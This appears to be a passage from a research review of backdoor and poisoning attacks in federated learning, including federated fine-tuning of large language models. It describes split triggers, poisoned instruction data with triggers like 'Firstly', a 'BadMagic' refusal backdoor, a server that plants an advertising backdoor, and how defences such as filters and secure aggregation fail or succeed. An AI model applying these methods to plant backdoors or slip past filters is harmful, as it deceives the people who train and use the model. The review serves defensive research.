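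Suppose attack A succeeds 95 per cent of the time when the attackers leave and 30 per cent of the time 100 rounds later, while attack B falls from 90 to 60 per cent over the same period. If one paper reports only A's 95 per cent and another only B's 60 per cent, A appears far stronger, although B is nearly as strong at first and lasts much longer. The average of the two published figures, 77.5 per cent, is not the success rate of either attack at either time.

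Agreement among many papers doesn't help if they all copied the same flawed comparison. This happened with split triggers.

### The original claim for split triggers

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the distributed backdoor attack, which divides a trigger into pieces and gives one piece to each malicious client. For images, the trigger was four short bars, and each of four clients trained on images with only one bar. At test time, the attacker used all four bars together, a pattern no client had trained on.

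The split attack seemed much stronger than an attack by one client with the whole trigger. On handwritten digits, its success rate was still 89 per cent after 50 further rounds, compared with 21 per cent for the single attacker. It also did better against two robust rules. When the server used FoolsGold on the digit task, the split attack reached 91.6 per cent by round 30, while the single attacker reached 2.9 per cent. Against an approximate geometric median, the split attack's updates received more weight because they lay closer to the median.

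Xie and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by giving both attacks nearly the same total number of trigger pixels. But four clients that each add a quarter of the trigger to 20 images poison four times as many images as one client that adds the whole trigger to 20 images, using the same number of pixels. In the test where attackers took part in every round, the split attack also supplied four of the ten updates, while the single attacker supplied one. In the test with scaled updates, the four clients attacked in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, while the single attacker attacked only in round 18.

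Xie and colleagues explain the FoolsGold result by noting that, although FoolsGold gave each of the four attackers a smaller weight than it gave the single attacker, the four weights could add up to more. This explanation suggests that the number of attackers mattered.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the claim that splitting a trigger makes an attack stronger and harder to detect, but Dao and colleagues later found split triggers weak when the server samples clients at random. Later attacks often used more clients. FCBA, for example, gives each of 14 malicious clients a different combination of the trigger's four pieces, so comparing it with the original four-client attack again changes the number of attackers.

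Lian and colleagues found that none of the 19 studies they surveyed compared a split trigger with the whole trigger while keeping the attackers the same. Twelve took no measurements during honest training after the attack, so they provide no evidence that the backdoors last.

Lian and colleagues then audited 15 papers, published between 2021 and 2025, that used the distributed attack to test a defence or as a baseline for another attack. In four papers, it is unclear how many clients carried out the attack, and in eight, whether those clients took part in every round or only when the server selected them. None of the 15 tested whether a single piece of the trigger still worked. Lian and colleagues deliberately chose the papers from major conferences, so the proportions may not hold for the whole literature.

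### Separating the attackers from the split

Lian and colleagues tested what splitting the trigger contributes by adding the missing comparison, in which four attackers all use the whole trigger. They carried out 875 training runs across nine combinations of data and network. Twenty early runs crashed because of an error in handling one defence, and corrected runs replaced them.

In the main experiment, the server selected ten of 100 clients per round. The attack lasted 200 rounds, followed by 100 rounds of honest training. Four malicious clients would send about 80 updates during the attack, and a single one about 20. The attackers didn't scale their updates. The table gives mean success rates in per cent for the whole trigger on small colour photographs. The trigger's bars were close together, as in the original attack, and there was no defence.

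| Malicious clients | Trigger used in training | End of attack | 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Whole | 51.5 | 17.2 |
| Four | Whole | 87.0 | 53.2 |
| Four | One piece each | 86.4 | 43.6 |
| Four | Two overlapping pieces each | 88.4 | 56.6 |

Going from one attacker to four raised the success rate by about 36 points at both measurement times. Splitting the trigger among the four made almost no difference at first but lowered the rate by nearly 10 points later. Using overlapping pieces of the trigger removed that loss, with half as many trigger pixels as the whole trigger.

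Other combinations of data, network and timing showed the same contrast. Adding attackers raised the average success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 points, and the rate rose in every repetition. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the average rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points, depending largely on where the pieces were.

The second range applies only where local training could be tuned equally for both attacks. Lian and colleagues first chose the number of local passes over the data by testing the attack with the whole trigger. On two small networks for greyscale images, this gave two passes, often too few to plant a split trigger, and the split attack scored up to 56 points lower than the whole trigger. With six passes, the split attack matched or slightly beat the whole trigger on average.

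They also repeated the original test with scaled updates, but with different learning rates. After 100 honest rounds, the split attack kept 8.5 points more than a single attacker who attacked once, consistent with the original claim. But four attackers who each used the whole trigger kept 22.8 points more than the single attacker. One attacker who attacked four times came within about 6 points of those four attackers. The original advantage therefore came mostly from attacking four times.

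Splitting the trigger did not help attackers evade filters either. Lian and colleagues tested FLAME and a version of Krum on colour photographs, as well as FLTrust, which compares each update with one that the server computes on clean data. These defences accepted updates from the split-trigger attack no more often than updates from the whole-trigger attack. The split trigger succeeded 3 to 9 per cent of the time, compared with 9 to 28 per cent for the whole trigger.

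### What a model learns from the pieces

To test whether the model had learned to recognise the combined bars only as a group, Lian and colleagues measured the success rate of every possible combination of pieces. The best single piece worked a median of 86 per cent as often as the whole trigger in models trained on separate pieces, but only 19 per cent as often in models trained on the whole trigger.

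Split training produced several triggers that each worked to some extent. In 19 of 60 models trained this way, one piece alone reached a success rate of at least 80 per cent. No model needed all four pieces.

A repair that stops the whole trigger from working might therefore leave a piece of it that still works. Lian and colleagues tried three repairs with 100 clean images. Fine-tuning, alone or after pruning, left the backdoors in place. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and then trains the model to ignore it, reduced the success rate of the whole trigger to between 12 and 58 per cent and lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 10 points. It also weakened the single pieces, and no model still responded to a piece after it had stopped responding to the whole trigger. An evaluator who tests only the whole trigger, however, would miss a piece that still worked.

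### When splitting helps

The position of the trigger's pieces made a large difference. After 100 honest rounds, the split attack was 9.6 points behind the same attackers using the whole trigger when the four bars were close together, but 16.6 points ahead when Lian and colleagues moved the bars to the corners of the colour photographs. Splitting also helped with a second network, with greyscale versions of the photographs and with traffic signs. The split backdoor was also harder to remove. After Neural Cleanse, the split trigger in the corners still worked 58 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the whole trigger.

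Xie and colleagues had found the opposite. In their tests on images, the attack had a low success rate when the pieces of the trigger were in the corners. They suggested that the network combines information mainly from neighbouring pixels, so it could not recognise pieces so far apart as one trigger. If each piece becomes its own trigger, as the later results indicate, the network wouldn't need to combine them.

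The training conditions may explain part of the disagreement. Xie and colleagues multiplied each malicious update by 100 and sent it once, whereas Lian and colleagues used ordinary updates over many rounds. In Lian and colleagues' tests, the corner layout also failed on the two small greyscale networks, scoring about 63 points lower, but they did not retest it with more local training. Nobody has run both procedures under the same conditions.

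The corner result is also less certain than the effect of adding attackers, because Lian and colleagues added these tests after seeing their main results and repeated each one five times. If splitting made no difference, all five repetitions would show effects in the same direction by chance one time in 16. The experiments cover only small patches on images, so they don't show whether splitting helps with text or natural triggers.

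### What a sound evaluation must report

Lian and colleagues turn these problems into a checklist for attacks that involve several clients. Most of it also applies to other backdoor experiments.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number of malicious clients, and how many took part in each round | The share of malicious clients alone doesn't show how often they acted |
| Number and weight of malicious updates, poisoned examples and trigger pixels | One attack may simply have had more resources |
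| Results for the whole trigger with the same attackers and layout | This isolates the effect of splitting |
| Position of the pieces and amount of local training | Either can reverse the result |
| Success rate of single pieces and combinations, before and after any defence | A piece may work alone |
| Success rate after a period of honest training | A high rate during the attack doesn't show that the backdoor lasts |
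| Clean accuracy at every reported time | The attack may have ruined the model |
| Share of malicious updates that the defence accepted | This shows whether the filter failed |

A comparison of whole-trigger and split-trigger attacks can't match every resource at once. In the experiment on colour photographs, the whole trigger had 24 pixels and each piece had six. If both attacks poison the same number of images, the whole-trigger attack uses four times as many pixels, and matching the pixel total requires the split attack to poison four times as many images. An evaluator has to state which quantity the comparison holds fixed, or report both versions.

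The checklist also includes strong single-client attacks as baselines and the results of individual runs. An average alone can make an unreliable attack look moderately successful. On one digit network, the split attack had an average success rate of 36 per cent with a standard deviation of 49 points, because it worked in some runs and failed almost completely in others.

Given the experiments with IBA and Krum described earlier, an evaluator should also test optimised triggers on an unpoisoned model and state what the attacker knows about the defence.

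## Evidence from deployed systems and from fine-tuning large models

In many of the experiments above, the attacker controlled a tenth or more of the clients. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so a tenth would be 100 million phones. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that such assumptions have led researchers to exaggerate the danger of poisoning. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google.

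### What a realistic attacker could control

They argue that shares of this size are implausible because an attacker who wants to alter updates has to break into each device and keep access to it. They put the limit at about 0.01 per cent of clients. They allow up to 0.1 per cent for attacks that poison a device's data, because these don't require access to the app's internals. In a system with a billion phones, these limits are 100,000 and one million phones. At their price of about $25 for a cheap phone, 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million, and the quarter of all clients that some published attacks assume would cost $6.25 billion.

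The attacker would also have to evade malware scanners and Android's device checks, and rewrite the attack code whenever the app changed. A team that could do this might earn more from ransomware or stolen passwords. An insider at the app's maker could reach far more clients, but could probably also control the server, which most of this research assumes is honest.

A realistic attacker also knows less about the model. A phone receives the model being trained only when the server selects that phone, and it uses a different model for predictions. An attacker who only poisons data therefore has to prepare the poison without seeing the model being trained. By this argument, only attackers who have broken into devices can use triggers that adapt to the global model, such as A3FL's.

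### Results at realistic shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated systems with 1,000 to 34,000 clients and selected 25 to 50 per round. They tested untargeted attacks, which are meant to lower accuracy on all inputs. The table gives percentage accuracy when the server used plain averaging.

| Data | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Altered updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
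| Handwriting | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| Small colour photographs | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase records | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The handwriting figures are uncertain because the same paper's results section lists losses of about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 points for altered updates, instead of 2 and 10.

Simple defences removed most of the damage. With norm clipping, a trimmed mean or a version of Krum that keeps several updates, accuracy fell by at most 1 point at these shares. Even when 1 per cent of clients were malicious, it fell by less than 1 point in most cases. Limiting how much data each client could contribute was enough to make data poisoning largely harmless.

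Clipping protected the model about as well as the more elaborate rules and needs much less computation. Production systems may select up to 5,000 clients per round, for which Krum would have to compare about 12.5 million pairs of updates, while clipping only measures each update's length. In a very long run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent of clients altering their updates, clipping lost less than 5 points of accuracy and the other two rules lost none.

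In groups of up to 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, data poisoning failed even against plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test altered updates in such groups because they consider it unlikely that an attacker could break into a professionally run company and stay there throughout training. Their experiments did not test that judgement.

### Why these results do not cover backdoors

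Shejwalkar and colleagues score each attack by the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. If an attacker ruins the model after that peak, the score barely changes. This measure is reasonable for an untargeted attack, since an operator can go back to the most accurate version. But an operator who suspects a backdoor can't use clean accuracy to find a version without one.

One explanation for the robustness of averaging is that clients are selected at random, so many rounds include no malicious client. If 0.01 per cent of clients are malicious, about 0.5 per cent of rounds include an attacker when each round has 50 clients, and about 39 per cent do when each has 5,000. Between attacks, honest training repairs general damage to the model, but it does little against a backdoor whose trigger honest clients never see.

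An earlier result suggests that a backdoor can work at these shares. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed eight clients, exactly 0.01 per cent of the total, to backdoor a word-prediction model through model replacement. But the attackers who only poisoned data made up 0.5 per cent, five times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

The server in that comparison had no defence, and clipping would weaken model replacement. But when clipping worked for Sun and colleagues, honest clients' correctly labelled examples also helped counter the attack. For a large phone system, the more relevant test would combine clipping, 0.01 per cent malicious clients and a trigger absent from honest data.

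### The price of fake clients

An attacker can also register fake clients, which run on emulators or rented devices and hold no real user's data. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares the cost of fake clients with that of compromising real ones, assuming that control of a botnet device costs $1 and that one device in 100 runs the target application. An attacker who wants 200 real clients would therefore have to buy control of 20,000 devices for $20,000, whereas any device can run a fake client.

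They also propose a hybrid attack, in which the attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data, and uses the generated images to work out harmful updates for many fake clients. The table shows untargeted attacks on a classifier for small colour photographs. The system had 1,000 real clients, the server combined updates using the median, and a fifth of all clients were malicious.

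| Compromised clients | Fake clients | Cost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 251 | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 | 249 | $250 | 13.3% |
| 3 | 247 | $300 | 11.7% |
| 5 | 244 | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 | 0 | $20,000 | 10.6% |

With ten classes, random guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy. One compromised client and a set of fake clients thus did nearly as much harm as 200 compromised clients, at about an eightieth of the cost. Clipping did not prevent this kind of damage either. With a tenth of the clients malicious, accuracy fell to 52.5 per cent when all the attackers were fake clients and to 41.7 per cent when all were compromised clients.

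The attacker's cost depends mainly on the size of the system. To make up a tenth of the clients, an attacker needs about 111 fake clients in a system with 1,000 honest ones, but 111 million in a system with a billion. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that large phone applications can keep fake clients out, and see the main risk in applications built on third-party software with weaker checks. Their prices are assumed and exclude skilled labour. They too measured only overall accuracy, so the table doesn't show what a backdoor would cost.

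### What operators use and what secure aggregation hides

According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, plain averaging was the only aggregation rule that deployed federated applications used in 2021. Their examples are Google's keyboard, speech recognition for Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank. Mozaffari and colleagues repeated the claim in 2024. Both are researchers' accounts of other organisations' systems, and operators may have changed their methods since. Operators also rely on protection outside the training process, such as checks that a phone is genuine and unmodified.

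Secure aggregation restricts which defences an operator can add. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients have updates of 0.01, 0.02 and 1.00. The random numbers are 40 for the first and second clients, 7 for the first and third, and 25 for the second and third. The clients then send

$$0.01+40+7=47.01,\qquad 0.02-40+25=-14.98,\qquad 1.00-7-25=-31.00 .$$

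The random numbers cancel in the sum, which is 1.03, so the server can compute the average. It can't see that one client sent an update far larger than the others, so it can't use medians, Krum or filters. The phones have to clip their own updates, and the server needs proof that each one did. If the operator later finds a backdoor, it has no record of which client sent the harmful update.

### What a lack of reported incidents would show

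The attacks described above took place in simulations, so they don't show whether anyone has planted a backdoor in a deployed system. A lack of public reports wouldn't show that no one has, because operators can only report backdoors they notice. Accuracy on clean inputs doesn't reveal a backdoor, and a user who triggers one may see only a single odd suggestion. A company that did find a backdoor might also choose not to disclose it.

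Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a system contains a backdoor, and a 10 per cent chance that the public would have heard about the backdoor if it existed. If there are no public reports of one, the chance that the system contains a backdoor falls only to 9.1 per cent. If the public would have heard about 90 per cent of backdoors, the same lack of reports would lower it to 1.1 per cent. A lack of reports is therefore better evidence against backdoors that ordinary users would often trigger and complain about than against those with a secret trigger.

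Even untargeted attacks may go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator whose model reaches 80 per cent accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85 per cent without the attack.

### Low-rank adaptation and backdoor lifespan

Many organisations now start from a large model that somebody else has trained and adapt it to their own task. Sending billions of parameters in every round would be slow, so clients often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains only a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices:

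$$W = W_0 + BA .$$

If $W_0$ is a 768 × 768 matrix, it contains 589,824 numbers. With a rank of 2, $B$ has two columns and $A$ has two rows, so a client trains and sends only 3,072 numbers. The set of these small matrices for the whole model is called an adapter.

*Watch Out for the Lifespan* (2025) tested whether a smaller adapter leaves less room for a backdoor. In its experiment, 100 clients adapted a vision transformer, an image model with 86 million parameters, to classify satellite photographs. Five of the clients were malicious. The server selected ten clients per round and clipped every update.

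When the attack lasted 200 rounds, lower ranks made the backdoor last longer. Its success rate fell below 60 per cent after about 330 rounds when clients trained all the weights, after 760 with rank 32, and after 970 with rank 8. With rank 2, it was still above 60 per cent when training ended at round 1,500. These counts apparently include the 200 rounds of the attack. The backdoor also lasted longer with lower ranks in tests on colour photographs and traffic signs.

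A 30-round attack reversed the order among the adapters. A low rank slows all learning, including learning the backdoor, which took 53 rounds to reach a 95 per cent success rate at rank 2 and 30 at rank 32. At low ranks, the short attack ended before the backdoor was fully established, and honest training soon removed it. After a long attack, the same slowness protects the backdoor because honest updates change the adapter very little. The number of attackers matters for the same reason, and with only two malicious clients, the lifespans for the three ranks were almost equal, between 577 and 589 rounds.

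Resetting 1 per cent of the adapter's parameters to their starting values every five rounds made the rank-2 backdoor fade within a few hundred rounds and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. The experiments used only image models, so they don't show how rank affects a backdoor's lifespan in a language model.

### Poisoned text on honest clients

Language models usually learn to follow requests through instruction tuning, training on pairs of instructions and good answers. Companies often collect these pairs from public websites or paid contributors, so an attacker can publish poisoned examples and wait for honest clients to use them. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) studied this in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, using ten honest clients, two 7-billion-parameter models (Vicuna and Llama 2), and rank-4 adapters. The triggers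 were the word "Firstly" or a few meaningless letter pairs.

When poisoned examples made up a tenth of the training data and were spread across all clients, the backdoors succeeded 93 to 99.5 per cent of the time. With 2 per cent poisoned, the success rate still exceeded 70 per cent. Robust aggregation can't be expected to help here, because the average honest update contains the backdoor.

The success rate depends heavily on how many clients hold poisoned examples. With the poisoning ratio fixed at 10 per cent, the success rate was below 1 per cent when one client in ten was affected and above 60 per cent when four in ten were. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Krum and FreqFed, a filter that looks for unusual frequency patterns in updates, kept the success rate near zero as long as fewer than half the clients were affected, but both failed once affected clients formed the majority. These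 results contradict the paper's abstract, which states that existing defences are fundamentally ineffective against this threat.

They also measured how strongly the combined update pointed towards the backdoor. This signal rose quickly, peaked and then faded, because a model that has learned the backdoor no longer makes errors on the poisoned examples. Affected clients then send nearly the same updates as everyone else, so a filter switched on late in training may detect nothing unusual.

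### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

The very low success rate with one affected client fits the common hope that honest data dilutes a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can also have the opposite effect. Their experiments used centralised training, mostly on language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

In one experiment, researchers instructed a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but they carried traces of the instruction that a copy of the same model could learn. A copy trained on 5,000 of these lists alone never answered in German. When the training also included 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users, the copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

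Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the trigger (Michael) always appears together with the task (number lists), so training can attribute the German to either one. It favours the task, which is the more prominent feature and is absent from ordinary conversation. Clean lists without German rule out the task as the cause and leave the trigger. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the model learns a share

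$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

of the planted behaviour. Here $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of the same kind, and $a$ and $c$ express how strongly training resists changing its response to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L=0.03$. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises it to 0.76, while unrelated examples leave it at 0.03.

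A small digit classifier behaved similarly. The poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch, all labelled 7. The patch almost always made the classifier output 7 on those five digits, with or without extra clean data. Adding clean images of the same digits raised the patch's success rate on other digits from 9.8 to 60.5 per cent.

Honest clients in federated learning supply this kind of clean data, since they train on the same task without the trigger. Their data could strengthen a backdoor that looks harmless when someone tests the poisoned data alone. But many federated attackers already mix clean examples into their training, as in model replacement and the BackFed tests, so the honest clients' data may help them little.

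The centralised results also leave out important parts of federated training. Clarke and colleagues trained on all the data together, while federated clients train separately and the server averages the results. They mixed in the clean data during the attack, so the experiments don't show what honest training does after the attackers leave. The German effect disappeared when they replaced the AdamW optimiser with plain gradient descent, which many federated clients use. When poisoned examples became so rare that an average batch held fewer than one, adding clean data weakened the backdoor again. Poisoned examples may well be that rare when an attacker controls 0.01 per cent of the clients.

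### Filtering updates to language models

A server that can see individual adapters can try to identify the malicious ones. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the observation that malicious clients share a goal, so their updates resemble one another more than honest updates do. The server links two clients if their updates point in nearly the same direction. It then measures each client's position in the resulting network, for example by counting its links, and discards clients whose positions are unusual.

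The tests of FedGraph used ten clients, up to four of them malicious, and three models with about 7 billion parameters each. In one set of attacks, a trigger made Llama 2 give negative answers. Five versions of this attack succeeded 44 to 92 per cent of the time with plain averaging and never with FedGraph. FedGraph caught 95.5 per cent of the malicious updates and wrongly discarded 2.3 per cent of the honest ones. FLAME caught 16 per cent of the malicious updates and discarded half of the honest ones, which increased the attackers' share of the remaining updates.

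Chen and colleagues state in their abstract that FedGraph consistently brings attack success rates below 10 per cent, but their results include rates of 21 per cent for one attack that made Llama 2 answer forbidden questions and 29 to 50 per cent for attacks on sentiment classification. Many of these figures don't measure a backdoor. With plain averaging, one attack made Llama 2 answer forbidden questions 48 per cent of the time with the trigger and 44 per cent without it, so the poisoning had mainly weakened the model's refusals in general.

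The effect on ordinary performance is also unclear. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word, and a model that guesses evenly among all the words and word fragments in its vocabulary has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size. The plainly averaged model scored about 256,000, worse than any of the three models would score by guessing this way. FedGraph's score of 353 was far better but still poor, so the comparison doesn't show that FedGraph preserves a useful model.

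FedGraph also depends on there being several similar attackers. If honest updates are too different to be linked, the server can't distinguish a lone malicious client from the honest ones, because none of them have links. Attackers who know the method could try to make their updates less alike. Because the server has to compare individual updates, FedGraph doesn't work with secure aggregation.

### Fine-tuning without a server

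In decentralised fine-tuning, each participant sees only the adapters its neighbours send. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, connected 16 participants so that each had three neighbours. A single attacker trained its adapter to refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic". They tested Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (8 billion) on two data sets each. After 24 rounds, the backdoor worked on the attacker's neighbours 48 to 63 per cent of the time, depending on the model and data set, when averaged over repeated runs.

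One attacker in 16 thus did far more harm than one affected client in ten in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. The structure of the network probably explains much of the difference. Each of the attacker's neighbours averages only four adapters, including its own, so the attacker's adapter gets a quarter of the weight. The attacker also ignores the adapters it receives, so honest training never dilutes its own copy.

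The proposed defence, CHORUS, tests an adapter's behaviour instead of inspecting its parameters. A participant shows the received adapter an example of a refusal and checks how readily the adapter copies it, because backdoored adapters do so more often. The participant also searches for a refusal sentence that the adapter seems to have memorised. Neighbours share their findings and vote on the copying test. In the main experiments, CHORUS caught every malicious adapter, kept the attack success rate to at most 2.2 per cent and rejected at most 4.7 per cent of honest adapters.

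The tests made training three to four times slower. Biswas and colleagues also assume that most of each participant's neighbours are honest. Both tests check for refusals, so detecting a backdoor that inserted an advertisement would require different tests.

### When the server plants the backdoor

Filters on client updates offer no protection if the server is malicious. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloud company that runs the training for several clinics and secretly promotes one of them. A patient who adds "Can you suggest a clinic?" to a medical question unknowingly supplies the trigger, and the model answers the question and recommends the promoted clinic.

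The server inserts the backdoor after the last round, so no later honest training can weaken it. To do this, the server needs suitable examples, but it has none of the clients' data. When it used invented questions and answers, the backdoor worked 93 per cent of the time, but the average quality score for ordinary answers fell from 7.7 to 4.7 out of 10. With public medical data, the backdoor worked only 32 per cent of the time.

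Zhu and colleagues therefore have the server recover words from the clients' updates. A weight update reflects the words in the training text, so the server can test which words in the vocabulary fit it. Another language model then turns these words into realistic questions and answers, some of which contain the trigger and the advertisement. In the main tests on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, both with 8 billion parameters, the backdoor worked 75 to 100 per cent of the time, and ordinary answers stayed about as good as before. Recovering words from 5 per cent of the updates was enough for success rates of at least 90 per cent on Llama 3.1.

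Secure aggregation did not stop the attack in tests with four to six clients, because the attacker could still recover enough words from the combined update. This might be harder with thousands of clients. Adding noise to the updates on top of secure aggregation left the attack's success rate at 100 per cent and badly damaged the model's ordinary answers.

Even if the server could learn nothing from the updates, it could alter the model before releasing it. Zhu and colleagues suggest protocols that let clients verify the aggregation, but note that these still require a lot of resources for models with billions of parameters. Clients would also have to check that the model they receive is the one the aggregation produced, because this server tampers with the model after aggregation.
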